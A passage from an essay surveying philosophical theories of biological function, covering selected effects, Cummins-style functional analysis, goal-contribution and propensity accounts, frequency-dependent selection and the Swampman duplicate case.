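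One objection is that William Harvey identified the heart's function in 1616, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory, so he cannot have been talking about natural selection. Neander replied that she was analysing the concept present-day biologists use. Millikan replied that she was offering a theory of what functions are, not analysing anybody's concept. Justin Garson, a later defender, compares such a theory to the discovery that water is H₂O. Millikan's reply seems stronger, since people could recognise water before they knew any chemistry, and Harvey could likewise be right about the heart without knowing what made him right.

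### Earlier pumping, later hearts

According to *The Strangeness of Functions*, biologists who state a trait's function often intend to explain why the trait exists, and at first sight it is hard to see how one of its effects could do that. The selected effects theory removes the difficulty by distinguishing two sets of events that both go under the name "pumping":

1. In an ancestral population, some hearts pumped better than others, and offspring tended to inherit the difference.
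2. Animals with better hearts left more offspring, and so passed on more copies of the genes for building such hearts.
3. Many generations later, copies of those genes guided the growth of a heart in an embryo.
4. That heart pumps.

The pumping in step 1 helps to explain why the heart in step 3 exists. The theory does not rely on the pumping in step 4 for this, because by then the heart already exists. If the heart had stopped for good after its first beat, the explanation of its origin would be the same. Today's pumping can help to explain only the hearts of the animal's descendants.

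Defenders disagree over whether this explains why a particular heart exists or only why hearts are common. Garson, following the philosopher Elliott Sober, takes the second view. He thinks selection can explain why zebras generally have stripes, but inheritance and development explain why one zebra has them. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, prefers to trace the individual lineage, so that an animal was born with a heart partly because its ancestors had hearts that pumped. He can accept Sober's argument because he appeals to the successes of one line of ancestors, not to selection between that line and its rivals. Both accounts explain hearts by causes that came before them.

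### A heart that cannot pump

The theory easily accounts for the heart with a hole in its wall. Garson explains that whether an organ has a function depends entirely on its history, while its ability to perform that function depends on its present condition. The damaged heart has the same ancestry as a sound one, so pumping is still its function, and it malfunctions when it pumps too little.

A part also doesn't have to succeed often to have a function. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, as Millikan pointed out, but they exist because a few earlier sperm did. An account of function based on what a part usually does would wrongly imply that fertilising eggs is not the function of sperm.

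Garson calls functions normative only in the sense that a trait can fail to perform its function. Capraru, following Millikan, counts any measure from which things can depart as a norm, and an average is a norm in this sense. It does not follow from the history of hearts that a heart is obliged to pump. The theory explains what standard the surgeon applies in calling the heart defective, but it does not settle whether anyone ought to repair it.

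In 2001 Paul Sheldon Davies argued that the selected effects theory cannot account even for malfunction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objects that the theory sorts traits into kinds by their functions. If an organ counts as a heart only because it can do what selection favoured hearts for doing, then an organ that cannot pump is not a heart, so it cannot be a malfunctioning one.

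Ema Sullivan-Bissett replied in 2017 by adding a structural condition to the criteria for classifying traits, so that an organ with the structure of a heart can count as a heart whether or not it pumps. The condition has to be fairly loose, because a hole between the chambers is itself a departure from the normal structure, and it is hard to say how much damage it should allow. Descent may help with this. Christie and colleagues note that Millikan's groups of copied items correspond to what biologists call homologues, traits inherited from a common ancestor. A heart with a hole in it still grew from inherited instructions for building hearts, however badly it developed.

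Davies and Arno Wouters also doubted that malfunction matters much when biologists attribute functions. Sullivan-Bissett accepts that describing biologists' practice is a separate project, but holds that an account of mind and language needs the concept of malfunction even if that project does not. Garson is less conciliatory and thinks much of medicine would be incoherent if organs could not literally malfunction.

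### Feathers, and how far back to look

Feathers may have spread first because they helped animals attract mates, later because they provided warmth, and later still because they helped control flight. If a trait's function depended only on why it first spread, the function of an eagle's wing feathers would be to attract mates.

In 1994 Peter Godfrey-Smith restricted the relevant history to the recent past. On his "modern history" theory, a trait's function is the effect that explains why selection has recently kept the trait in the population. The function of flight feathers is therefore flight, whatever the first feathers did. A trait can also lose a function. Ostrich wings descend from wings that were used to fly, but no recent ostrich left more offspring by flying, so flight is no longer their function.

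Critics ask how recent the selection must be. Paul Griffiths suggested in 1993 that the theory should look at the last period that made an evolutionary difference, but this is still vague, and evidence about past selection is often poor. Capraru objects that flight by remote ancestors is still one of the causes of ostriches having wings at all, so a theory that identifies a trait's functions by looking at its causes must explain why this cause no longer counts. Godfrey-Smith can reply that he is explaining why traits are *still* there, which flight by remote ancestors does not explain. That reply is reasonable, but it changes the question from how hearts and wings arose to what maintains them.

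### Neurons, and rocks on a beach

Brains change within a lifetime, faster than copying and inheritance allow. In 2017 Garson generalized the theory to cover such changes. On his version, a trait's function is an activity that caused its differential reproduction *or* its differential retention (lasting longer than the alternatives) in a population. Neurons do not have offspring, but some outlast others in the same part of the brain. If a neuron does so because of a particular activity, Garson holds that this activity becomes its function. Similarly, an infant may learn that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a softer one. Success strengthens the disposition to cry that way, and bringing the father becomes the disposition's function.

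His main argument is that the same reasoning supports both versions. The older theory was attractive because it explained why a trait is there and how it can malfunction. Differential retention also explains both, so limiting functions to things that reproduce looks arbitrary.

The obvious objection concerns rocks. On a beach, the sea wears away soft rocks first, and the hard ones remain because they are hard. Nobody thinks that resisting the sea is what their hardness is for, or that a rock has malfunctioned if it erodes. Garson replied that selection requires a population, whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, and that rocks scattered on a beach erode separately. (The same requirement seems to exclude Boorse's split hose, since a single split has no rivals to outlast.)

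Neander then pointed out that rocks in a pile do affect one another, because the waves grind them together. Garson added the requirement that each member of a population interact with many others, not only with its neighbours. But every rock in a rockfall or a tumbling machine may collide with many others. Bourrat (2021) also objected that the generalized theory seems to give functions to things that intuitively lack them. Garson has since accepted that Peter Schulte's rockfall case calls for a substantial revision.

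The older theory requires reproduction, but this does not exclude every lifeless thing either. Clay crystals may go through a kind of natural selection under some conditions, and one could build a machine that copies smooth ball bearings more often than rough ones.

### Hawks and doves

Christie and colleagues began a wider dispute in 2022 by arguing that a selected effect often fails to explain why a trait exists, which was supposed to be the theory's special advantage. They accept that it does in the simplest cases. If biting flies avoid stripes and never change their preferences, striped zebras will replace plain ones, and deterring flies explains the stripes. But suppose the flies evolve to bite whatever kind of animal is most common. Stripes then deter flies only while striped animals are rare, and would attract flies if most animals became striped. Saying that stripes are for deterring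 flies leaves out the most important fact, which is that their effect depends on how common they are.

The clearest example is the hawk-dove game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith made famous. Two animals compete for a prize worth 2 units of reproductive success, and an injured animal loses 4 units. A hawk always fights, and a dove always backs down from a hawk.

- When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of taking the prize or suffering the injury, so each earns (2 − 4)/2 = −1 on average.
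- When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk earns 2 and the dove earns 0.
- When two doves meet, they share the prize and earn 1 each.

If a fraction $p$ of the population are hawks, and pairs meet at random, the average earnings are

$$\text{hawk: } -p + 2(1-p) = 2 - 3p \qquad\qquad \text{dove: } 1-p$$

| Share of hawks | A hawk earns | A dove earns | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.9 | hawks spread |
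| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 | hawks spread |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no change |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | doves spread |
| 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.1 | doves spread |

The population settles at half hawks and half doves, where each type earns 0.5 and selection favours neither. In general, the share of hawks at equilibrium is the value of the prize divided by the loss from injury, provided the loss is larger. Selection hasn't made the animals better off, since each would earn 1 in a population of only doves.

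A real case is the Gouldian finch of northern Australia. Red-headed birds are aggressive and drive black-headed ones from nest holes, but they fight one another so much that they have less time and energy for their chicks. In the wild, black-headed birds outnumber red-headed ones by about three to one. The selected effect of the red-heads' aggression is winning nest holes. Christie and colleagues object that this effect does not explain why a quarter of the birds are aggressive, or why both types survive. Models of the finches suggest that a population of only red-heads would collapse, so the black-heads are part of the reason there are any red-heads.

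Selection in changing conditions raises the same problem without any fighting. Suppose good and bad years are equally common. One plant produces 1 unit of offspring in a good year and 0.5 in a bad one, while another produces 0.71 every year. The first has the higher average, 0.75, but reproduction multiplies from year to year. Over one good year and one bad year, the first plant's line changes by a factor of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second's by 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5041, so the second line slowly comes to outnumber the first. If we base the function on the occasions when the steady plant did better, we count only the bad years, but the plant's success also depends on how much less it produces in the good years.

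### What Okasha and Garson reply

Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, agrees that the function of aggression does not fully explain why there are aggressive finches, but he denies that a selected effect ever fully explains anything. Even for a trait that everyone in the population has, a complete explanation would mention its genetic basis and the available alternatives. The theory requires only that the function can be worked out from the full history, not the reverse.

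Christie and colleagues also describe a population that starts with only red-heads and is then invaded by black-heads. The red-heads' share falls until it reaches equilibrium, so selection never increases it, and they conclude that aggression has no selected function in this population. Okasha replies that selection can maintain a trait without having spread it.

The game's payoffs support him. Suppose hawks had to share the prize when they met a dove, but still injured one another. A hawk would then earn $-p + (1-p) = 1-2p$ on average. A dove would earn 1 from every meeting, so hawks would do worse than doves whenever there were any hawks at all, and selection would remove them. Neither type has an advantage at the equilibrium, but hawks are only there because they win prizes from doves.

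According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Garson replied in 2022 that Christie and colleagues had mistaken what the theory is meant to explain. The old puzzle about final causes was how an effect could help explain its own cause, and a partial contribution answers that. Elsewhere Garson mentions the ruff, a wading bird in which about 1 per cent of males look like females. He is content to explain why there are any such males, and he thinks their unusual features have functions even though selection keeps them rare. Kingsbury likewise holds that any degree of selection is enough to give a trait a function.

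Christie and colleagues expected this kind of reply. If a partial contribution is enough, they argue, other theories of function can offer one too, because keeping an animal alive also helps explain why its heart exists. They add that stethoscopes have saved many lives, so the heart's noise might gain a function after all. This second point is easier to answer, because the noise would need to have helped people whose hearts were easier to diagnose leave more offspring than people with quieter hearts, through a heritable difference. Dewey develops the first point in *Pressing Christie, Brusse, et al.’s Objection* by asking why the theory singles out selected effects from all the other factors that a full explanation needs.

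On backward causation, Garson and Okasha seem to have the stronger argument, since a past event that is only part of an explanation is still in the past. But Christie and colleagues weaken the claim that selected effects are the *only* functions that explain why a trait is there.

Okasha himself identifies a more serious limit. Male side-blotched lizards have orange, blue or yellow throats. Aggressive orange males defeat blue ones, blue males defeat yellow ones, and yellow males, which look like females and sneak matings, defeat orange ones. Each type spreads until the type that defeats it catches up, so their proportions rise and fall in a cycle. Orange males spread in the past because of particular effects, such as holding territories with many females, so on this theory their aggression has a function. Okasha thinks this is wrong, because at any time most of the lizards are following a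 losing strategy. If only traits that are useful now count, functions will come and go with the cycle.

Okasha therefore thinks the theory works well where selection leads to a stable equilibrium. Shea (2024), in *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?*, also describes such functions as picking out outcomes that natural selection has stabilized. The historical theory therefore also involves dynamical stability, but of a population over many generations rather than of the body of an animal alive today.

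### Heart failure and short sight

Christensen and Bickhard, in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*, complain that the selected effects theory treats heart failure and mild short-sightedness alike, as failures to do what selection favoured. The theory does not rank one above the other, though the difference matters a great deal to the animal. Heart failure usually kills, but a mildly short-sighted monkey may hardly suffer. It might miss some fruit or misread another monkey's intentions, but it might also manage by listening harder and watching how the rest of the troop reacts to predators.

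They consider the reply that past selection was stronger on hearts than on sharp sight. They answer that the definitions depend only on whether selection favoured an effect, not on how strongly. Even if a theorist added the strength of past selection to the definitions, it would not measure the harm to a particular animal now. The same degree of short sight could be fatal to a monkey living alone and trivial to one with attentive companions, although the two have the same evolutionary history.

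A defender can accept all this and say that the theory was never meant to measure severity. The theory identifies what has failed, and a doctor or biologist can then study the animal as it is to work out the consequences and rank failures by danger. Jerome Wakefield's account of mental disorder already divides the work this way. Wakefield defines a disorder as a "harmful dysfunction", and past selection is relevant only to whether there is a dysfunction.

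This answer keeps the theory consistent, but it relies on ranking failures by what the animal needs to stay alive now, and Christensen and Bickhard think biological norms come from those needs. If present needs can determine that one failure is worse than another, they might also determine whether something is a failure at all.

### What the animal is after now

History also does not settle much of what an animal's behaviour is aimed at. Okasha cites the human craving for sugar as a trait that was useful in past environments but is badly suited to the present one. Someone reaching for a third slice of cake wants the cake, not the benefit that sugar brought her ancestors. Garson's generalized theory can also take account of her own past, because earlier rewards may have strengthened the habit. But the theory can give one mechanism conflicting functions. Garson accepts that the brain's reward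 system may have the evolved function of pursuing food and the acquired function of pursuing cocaine. We have to look at a person's present state to find out which of these she is pursuing at a given moment.

Capraru combines the two kinds of fact. He calls an attractor a "homestate" if a system reaches it partly by adjusting to disturbances. He thinks a part has a function only if the causal history of its origin sets a norm that it contribute to the homestates of the organism that produced it, so reaching a homestate is not enough by itself. The homestates depend on how the organism works now, and they can conflict. Safety and a full stomach are both homestates for an antelope, and at a dangerous watering hole it may have to risk one need to meet another.

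Tugby suggests in *Teleology* that statements about function are at least partly about what a thing can do here and now. This is hard to accept for a ruined heart, which may have no capacity to pump, but it suits behaviour better. When the wind blows a homing pigeon off course, selection among its ancestors can explain why it has the equipment to correct its flight, but not why it turns towards one particular loft, which may be newer than the pigeon. To explain that, we need to know what the bird has learned, where it is, and how it responds to the difference between its location and home.

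## Blood circulation: functions as contributions to a capacity

A physiologist can work out how blood gets from the heart to the foot and back without knowing anything about the animal's ancestors. She has to find out what the parts can do and how they fit together. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, based his account of functions in science on this kind of inquiry. He thought we state the heart's function to explain what the circulatory system can do, whereas most philosophers before him had assumed we state it to explain why the animal has a heart.

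His first argument against the older assumption is that other things can do the heart's job. Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel had asked whether one could deduce the presence of a heart from the fact that blood circulates. An artificial pump can also keep blood moving, so circulation shows only that something is pumping. Even a valid deduction would not explain why the heart is there. We can deduce a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height. Likewise, the circulation that a heart produces is not one of the causes of that heart.

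Etiological theorists answer that the circulation produced by ancestral hearts is one of the causes of present-day hearts. Cummins rejected this as well. He argued that an organism has whatever parts its inherited genetic plan specifies, regardless of what those parts do. For example, many single-celled freshwater organisms have a contractile vacuole, which expels excess water. Some marine species have one too, although they have no excess water to expel. On this argument, selection can remove a bad plan from the population but cannot rewrite it. Cummins is right that selection cannot rewrite a plan, but past successes still matter to the individual, because an animal inherits a plan only if its parents' hearts kept beating until they bred.

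### Taking the circulation apart

Cummins's method has four steps:

1. Choose a capacity of the whole system, such as the capacity to carry oxygen, food and waste around the body.
2. Find simpler capacities of the parts which, when the parts exercise them in the right order, add up to the capacity of the whole.
3. Call each part's contribution its function, relative to this analysis.
4. Do the same for each part, and stop when general laws of physics and chemistry explain what is left.

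| System | Capacity to explain | What the parts contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Circulatory system | carrying materials around the body | the heart pumps, the arteries take blood out, the veins bring it back |
| Heart | pumping blood in one direction | the chambers fill and contract in sequence, the valves stop blood flowing back |
| Valve | letting blood through one way only | the flaps open under pressure from one side and close under pressure from the other |

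Below the level of the valve, the analysis soon reaches the stiffness of tissue and the pressure of a liquid, and physical explanations replace functional ones. Above that level, what the system can do depends in large part on how its parts are organized. If all the chambers of a heart contracted at once, each would still be able to contract, but the heart would pump less blood.

Formally, the function of a part $x$ in a system $s$ is to do $F$, relative to an analysis of how $s$ is able to do $G$, if $x$ can do $F$ in $s$ and the analysis adequately explains $s$'s ability to do $G$ partly by citing $x$'s ability to do $F$. Here $x$ is the heart, $F$ is pumping, $s$ is the circulatory system and $G$ is carrying materials. The definition does not refer to any later event. A capacity is a present property, just as sugar is soluble before it dissolves.

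### Calf muscles on a long flight

Blood in a seated passenger's feet has to flow up to the heart, but by the time it reaches the veins it has lost most of the pressure the heart gave it. The deep veins of the leg run among the muscles, so the calf squeezes them when it contracts, and one-way valves inside them let the blood move only upwards. When a passenger sits still for many hours, the calf no longer pumps the blood this way, and the slow-moving blood may form a clot, a condition called deep vein thrombosis.

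Christensen and Bickhard use the example against the selected effects theory. They ask whether pumping blood is a function of the calf muscles, and think an etiological theorist will find the question perplexing, because many features of the body contribute to circulation whether or not selection shaped them for it. The question is easy to answer with Cummins's method. If the contractions help to explain how blood returns from the leg, then helping it return is one of the calf's functions relative to that analysis.

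The etiological theorist could answer with a suggestion of Millikan's, reported by Christensen and Bickhard, that an effect of one part can be its proper function if selection favoured another part for making use of that effect. The valves in the leg veins seem to be such a part, since they turn a squeeze into an upward flow. Christensen and Bickhard reply that the part using the effect may itself do several things, so no single use clearly explains why it is there. A doctor can advise passengers to walk up and down the aisle without this question being settled.

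### What a fossil jaw can show

In *Function Without Purpose* (1994), the philosopher Amundson and the biologist Lauder argue that anatomists rely on functions of Cummins's kind all the time. An anatomist studying how a fish's jaw crushes things may find that one muscle moves a bone into position to support part of a grinding motion. She may have chosen the jaw because the fish eats snails, but her analysis does not depend on that. If she later learned that the fish also uses its jaw to make mating sounds, she would not have to revise what she had said about the muscle. They also describe work by Walter Bock and Gerd von Wahlert, who thought an anatomist might test a muscle at 40 per cent of its resting length even if it never contracts by more than 10 per cent in the living animal.

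The same reasoning applies to bones. Suppose scars on a fossil jaw show that the closing muscle pulled 3 cm from the joint, at right angles to the jaw. By the law of the lever, a tooth 6 cm from the joint would press on food with half the muscle's force, and a tooth 2 cm from the joint with one and a half times the muscle's force. A palaeontologist who can estimate the size of the muscle can therefore estimate the force of the bite. To find the selected effect of the back tooth, she would also need to know which variants competed in that population and why some left more offspring. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Amundson and Lauder hold that this information is generally unavailable for extinct organisms, so palaeontology has to depend on Cummins's method. They think it is nearly as hard to get for living organisms.

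This argument is about evidence, so it leaves open that a function nobody can discover might still exist. But it counts against the claim that evolutionary biologists always mean selected effects by "function". The anthology *Nature's Purposes* likewise groups M. J. S. Rudwick's essay on inferring function from fossils with Cummins's essay, in the part of the book on non-historical approaches.

Robert Brandon, whom Amundson and Lauder quote, thought in 1990 that biologists should reserve the word "function" for its evolutionary meaning to prevent confusion. Pluralists accept two notions of function, one for explaining why a trait exists and another for explaining how it contributes to what an organism can do. Allen and Bekoff had earlier left the two in tension, but in *Function, Natural Design, and Animal Behavior* (1995) they say that biology has a use for both. Even Millikan, whose theory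 is historical, treats "Cummins functions" as apparently useful in biology in *Biofunctions* (2002). Others have tried to merge the two notions by taking the fitness of the whole organism as the capacity to explain. Pluralism is sensible as a description of what biologists do, but it leaves open whether a trait with a Cummins function can ever malfunction.

### Heart sounds and tumours

Critics worry that the method assigns functions too freely. Cummins himself raised the problem with an analysis of "circulatory noise". Every part of the circulatory system makes a sound, the sounds combine into the noise typical of mammals, and the heart makes that noise throb. The analysis is correct, so throbbing might seem to be a function of the heart.

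Cummins replied that the value of an analysis increases with how much simpler the parts' capacities are than the whole's, how much they differ from it in kind, and how complex their organization is. Explaining the transport of oxygen by squeezing, opening and closing does well by these criteria, while explaining a noise by smaller noises does badly on all three. Cummins admitted that this is a matter of degree and that some philosophers would find it disappointing.

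Amundson and Lauder use the same criteria against other supposed counterexamples, such as the "function" of clouds in making rain. *Rethinking Biological Functions*, by Hanzhe Dong and Gualtiero Piccinini, objects that any causal role counts as a function on this theory, so a neuron's heat would count as much as its electrical signals. The criteria also weaken this objection, because only the signals figure in an analysis of how the brain processes information.

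Tumours are a harder case. A growing tumour draws in new blood vessels that supply its cells with oxygen, and some of those cells break away and form new tumours elsewhere. The vessels are simpler than the spread of the disease and different in kind from it, and the organization is complex. By Cummins's criteria this is an excellent analysis, so feeding the tumour is a function of the vessels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some commentators welcome this result, while others think it too far from what biologists normally mean by "function". An oncologist looking for a drug that blocks the vessels needs the analysis, but it doesn't justify saying that the vessels serve the patient badly or that the heart serves him well.

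### Who chooses the capacity?

The problem is step 1, where the analyst chooses the capacity. Bigelow and Pargetter (1987), in *Functions*, object that this makes functions depend on human interests, so kidneys have one function for an anatomist and another for a chef. They point out that biologists assume kidneys would have had their function even if nobody had existed to take an interest, and that some functions interest no one.

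This complaint is only partly right, because our interests determine which question we ask but not its answer. If someone asks how the body transports oxygen, the heart's pumping contributes and its thumping does not, whatever that person's interests are. The philosopher Carl Craver, who extended Cummins's approach to the level of molecules, accepts that the choice of capacity reflects an interest, and in 2013 he called his view of functions "perspectivalist". His position is consistent, but it gives up the claim that a heart is for pumping in a sense in which a tumour's vessels are not for feeding the tumour. Organizational theorists think they can keep this distinction by arguing that maintaining the whole organism is a capacity nobody has to choose.

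### When the heart cannot pump

On Cummins's definition, a part must be able to do whatever its function is, so he denies that a heart unable to pump has the function of pumping. He accepts that we speak differently about artifacts, and that a safety device may have the function of preventing accidents even if it cannot prevent them, because somebody intended it to. But organisms have no designer whose intentions could matter to science, and he sees no place for purposes in scientific analyses.

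Amundson and Lauder answer that the surgeon can identify a heart that does not pump without mentioning its function. Anatomists recognize parts by their position, their fine structure and their origin in the embryo. The muscle cells of a mammal's heart connect through junctions that no other tissue has, so even a severely malformed heart could be identified under a microscope. The surgeon can then truthfully add that most hearts pump, that this one does not, and that the patient will die without help. None of these claims requires a norm in the heart itself.

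Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that physiologists need, and use, a notion of normal function in addition to Cummins's to explain how bodies work. She has a point, since physiology textbooks describe a healthy heart, not an average of healthy and diseased ones. Conley (2023), in *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction*, tries to account for normal function while keeping Cummins's kind of analysis. As Dong and Piccinini summarize the proposal, a part malfunctions when it fails to play the role that similar parts play in similar systems. The standard for a heart then depends on what similar hearts do, and it would change if most of them were diseased.

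### What is typical of the species

Christopher Boorse had already combined a comparison of this kind with a fixed goal. In the theory he developed in the 1970s, a part's function is its contribution to the organism's goals, which for physiology are survival and reproduction. A part functions normally if it contributes at least about as much to these goals as the same part typically does in organisms of the same species, sex and age group. A heart malfunctions if its contribution falls well below that level.

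This solves several problems. The tumour's vessels have no function in the patient, because vessels of that sort do not typically help people survive or reproduce. The heart with a hole in it falls short of a standard, and a doctor can discover that standard by examining living people.

But a typical trait can be unhealthy. If an infection weakened the hearts of nearly everyone in a group, weak hearts would be typical and therefore normal under Boorse's theory. Boorse can sample over a longer period, but he then has to say how long, much as the selected effects theorist has to say how recent the relevant selection must be. The right amount of activity also depends on the situation. During hard exercise, the body sends blood to the muscles and digestion slows down. Dong and Piccinini treat this as a tradeoff, not a malfunction, so any standard has to specify the situation as well as the group.

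### A chance of surviving

Bigelow and Pargetter avoid backward causation by treating a function as a disposition, which a thing can have without ever exercising it. Glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and teeth can have a function even if they never chew food. For Bigelow and Pargetter, a trait has a function if it now gives its owner a *propensity*, or standing tendency, that improves the owner's chances of survival in its natural habitat.

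Suppose an animal with thick fur has a 0.6 chance of surviving the winter in its usual habitat, and an otherwise similar animal with thin fur has a 0.5 chance. The thick fur has a function, because it raises the chance by 0.1. Even if an avalanche then kills every thick-furred animal, their fur had that function. Bigelow and Pargetter leave open whether any significant increase is enough or the chance must pass some threshold.

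On this theory, a useful mutation has a function when it first appears, before selection has favoured it. We can then say without circularity that the trait later spread because it had that function. Bigelow and Pargetter consider this the main advantage over the selected effects theory, on which the trait has to spread before it has any function. They also extend "habitat" to the inside of the body. A kidney's natural habitat is a healthy animal, so a sound kidney keeps its function in a patient whose heart is failing, even if it can no longer keep him alive.

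Taken literally, the extended definition still gives no function to a heart that cannot pump, because such a heart would not improve its owner's chance of surviving even in an otherwise healthy body. Cummins also said that such a heart has no function. Bigelow and Pargetter could appeal to what hearts of its type would do, but then they would need Boorse's group or something like it to specify the type.

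They themselves worry about the noise of the heart, which has helped people survive since doctors began to listen to it. They are reluctant to call this a function, and suggest that the theory might exclude effects that are automatic by-products of something else. But calf muscles squeeze the veins as an automatic by-product of contracting beside them, so the same exclusion would mean that the calf muscles have no function in circulation.

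### Four goals

Dong and Piccinini defend the recent goal-contribution account, which adds to the list of goals. On their account, a function is a regular contribution by a type of trait, at a suitable rate in suitable circumstances, to organisms' survival, development or reproduction, or to their helping others. If a headache sends someone out to buy painkillers just before a bomb destroys his office, saving people from bombs does not become a function of headaches.

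The account applies to types of trait, so a heart that fails still belongs to a type that regularly keeps animals alive, and it malfunctions by not pumping when it should. A bacterium gains a function as soon as a mutation lets it digest a new sugar, though it is not obvious how a contribution that has only just begun can already be regular. Answering that the mutation *would* contribute reliably brings back Bigelow and Pargetter's propensity account.

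Dong and Piccinini justify their choice of goals by saying that populations of organisms must pursue them to continue existing. This fits survival and reproduction better than helping, which many species seem to do without. The facial cancer of Tasmanian devils is also a problem for this justification, because the cancer spreads from animal to animal through bites and so has a population of its own that lasts only while its cells survive and multiply.

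### Does any of this explain direction?

Boorse understands goal-directedness roughly as Sommerhoff and Nagel did, so he faces the same difficulties with the ball in the bowl. Dong and Piccinini object that being goal-directed seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a system's parts to have functions, and they do not require everything that contributes to a goal to be goal-directed. On their account, goals are outcomes that organisms need, whether or not any behaviour steers towards them. Bigelow and Pargetter's propensities do not have to involve steering either. For example, thick fur raises an animal's chance of surviving a winter without adjusting to anything.

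Cummins's method comes closest to an explanation, if we choose the right capacity. When a person stands up, blood sinks into the legs and pressure drops in the arteries near the heart. Receptors in the artery walls stretch less and signal less, and the brainstem responds by speeding up the heart and narrowing the vessels, which brings the pressure back up. This analysis breaks the capacity to hold blood pressure steady into sensing, signalling and correcting, and shows how the direction toward a steady pressure comes from parts that are working now.

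The analysis works equally well when the loop keeps blood pressure at the wrong level. In many people with long-standing high blood pressure, the receptors reset, and the reflex then holds the pressure near the higher value. Boorse can say that this value is untypical, and Bigelow and Pargetter can say that it shortens life, but the reflex itself counteracts a return to the healthy value.

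## The accidental duplicate: whether a function needs a history

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, which he called Swampman, leaves the swamp, goes home, greets Davidson's friends and writes philosophy, and nobody notices anything wrong.

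Davidson, who was interested in thought and language, held that Swampman cannot recognize Davidson's friends, since he has never met them. The same case raises a question about organs. Swampman's heart pumps blood as well as Davidson's did. By Cummins's method it has the function of pumping, because the method requires only a present capacity and a sound analysis of it. It also has that function on the organizational theory, because it keeps alive the body that feeds it. On the selected effects theory it has no function, because no parent passed on the genes for building it and no earlier heart's pumping helps to explain why it is there.

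### Millikan's answer

According to Christensen and Bickhard, Millikan accepted in 1989 that an accidental double of something with functions has no functions itself, even if the two match molecule for molecule, because the double lacks the right history. On this view, Swampman's heart pumps, but pumping is not its function, so the heart would not be malfunctioning if it stopped.

Many people find it hard to believe that a duplicate heart made by lightning would have no function, but Millikan gives their intuition little weight. She treats function as a theoretical kind, a category whose boundaries we learn by finding out what the clear cases have in common. Someone who calls every shiny yellow mineral gold is wrong about pyrite, and a chemist can correct him. If a history of selection unites hearts, eyes and wings, and explains why animals have them, then biologists can likewise correct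 our intuitions about the duplicate heart.

The comparison with gold supports only part of this. It shows that a theory can overrule intuition, but a lump of gold that formed by accident would still be gold because of the present structure of its atoms. Species are a better comparison for Millikan. Many biologists define them by descent, and by that definition a perfect copy of a tiger with no tiger parents would not be a tiger. The dispute is over whether functions are more like gold or more like tigers, and the Swampman case cannot settle it.

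Garson's broader version of the theory has a stranger result. The immune system, as García-Valdecasas and Deacon describe it, generates a huge variety of antibodies at random, removes those that bind to the body itself, and multiplies those that bind to an invader. Garson counts this as selection within a single lifetime. So if Swampman caught a cold, some of his antibodies would soon have the function of binding to the virus, while the heart pumping them round his body would still have no function.

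### Does the history make any difference?

Christensen and Bickhard use accidental doubles for an argument that does not depend on intuition. They conclude that historical functions are *epiphenomenal*, meaning that they have no effects of their own. The argument goes like this:

1. According to the etiological theory, a part has a function only if it has the right history.
2. Two animals could be physically identical now although only one of them has that history.
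3. The parts of one would then have functions, and the parts of the other would have none.
4. Physically identical animals do the same things in the same circumstances.
5. So whatever difference it makes to have functions, it is not a causal difference.

Both hearts move blood, so pumping has effects in both. The argument implies only that the further fact, that pumping is the function of one heart and not of the other, has no effects.

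Christensen and Bickhard object that this theory treats a certain history as what having a function consists in, and not only as a cause of the function. A defender will reply that selection among ancestors is a causal process and that scientists often appeal to causes in the distant past, but Christensen and Bickhard accept distant causes. The pumping of ancestral hearts helped give Davidson's heart its shape, and the shape affects his blood. But once the heart has that shape, whether selection or lightning produced it makes no difference to the blood.

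This is correct, but it is also true of many legitimate properties, such as sunburn, which Davidson uses as an example in the same essay. The sun and a lamp could leave two people's skin in exactly the same condition, but only the person burned by the sun would have sunburn. Doctors still find the word useful because it identifies the cause of the burn and how the patient can avoid another.

Biologists rely on such properties too. A chimpanzee's hand and a human hand are homologous because both descend from the hand of a common ancestor. A hand made by lightning would grip just as well but would not be homologous to either. *An evolutionary approach to Function* (2013) says that biologists most often work out the function of an unknown structure by looking at a homologous one. The paper makes homology part of the definition of function, so that the two hands can have the same function because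 of each other. Swampman's hand is not homologous to any other, so it would have no function by this definition either.

The critic therefore has to add the premise that a function, unlike sunburn, ought to be a property that affects what happens now. Christensen and Bickhard admit that the strength of their objection depends on this premise.

García-Valdecasas and Deacon offer one reason to accept the premise. An organism must do physical work at every moment to stay alive, and natural selection does none of this work. They call selection a passive filter, which only blocks or lets through traits that already work. In their view, a function with no causal role would be only a "rhetorical" gloss on the biology. But a selected effects theorist can fully describe the heart's work, down to the energy its muscle uses, and deny only that this work makes pumping the heart's function. To refute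 this position, the critic has to show that functions must exist before selection starts, which the next case is meant to do.

### The first animal with a useful mutation

Every trait that selection has favoured first appeared in some animal. Suppose an animal detects light with a flat patch of cells, and one of its offspring is born with a mutation that folds the patch into a shallow cup. One side of the cup now shades the other, so the offspring can tell where the light is coming from. Twenty generations later, a descendant has a cup of exactly the same shape, which works the same way.

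If selection has favoured the cup in the meantime, the descendant's cup has the function of detecting direction and the founder's did not. Garson accepts results like this. According to García-Valdecasas and Deacon, he holds that a trait has no function until it has been through several rounds of selection. So an ordinary mutation is enough to raise the problem of causal difference.

Christensen and Bickhard also argue that the theory is inconsistent. Selection could favour the cup only if the cup was already useful to the founder. But "useful" is a normative word, since whatever is useful is good in some way. Selection therefore presupposes a norm, so it cannot be the original source of biological norms.

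García-Valdecasas and Deacon make a similar charge. They think a trait's immediate benefit to the body determines its function, and that selection afterwards preserves, or "ratifies", the trait. Because selection can only act on traits that are already doing something, they argue that tracing a function's source to selection leads to a vicious regress. They also point out that selection eliminates many useful traits only because something slightly better comes along. Darwin's account of the eye assumes that each simple eye worked well enough until a better one replaced it.

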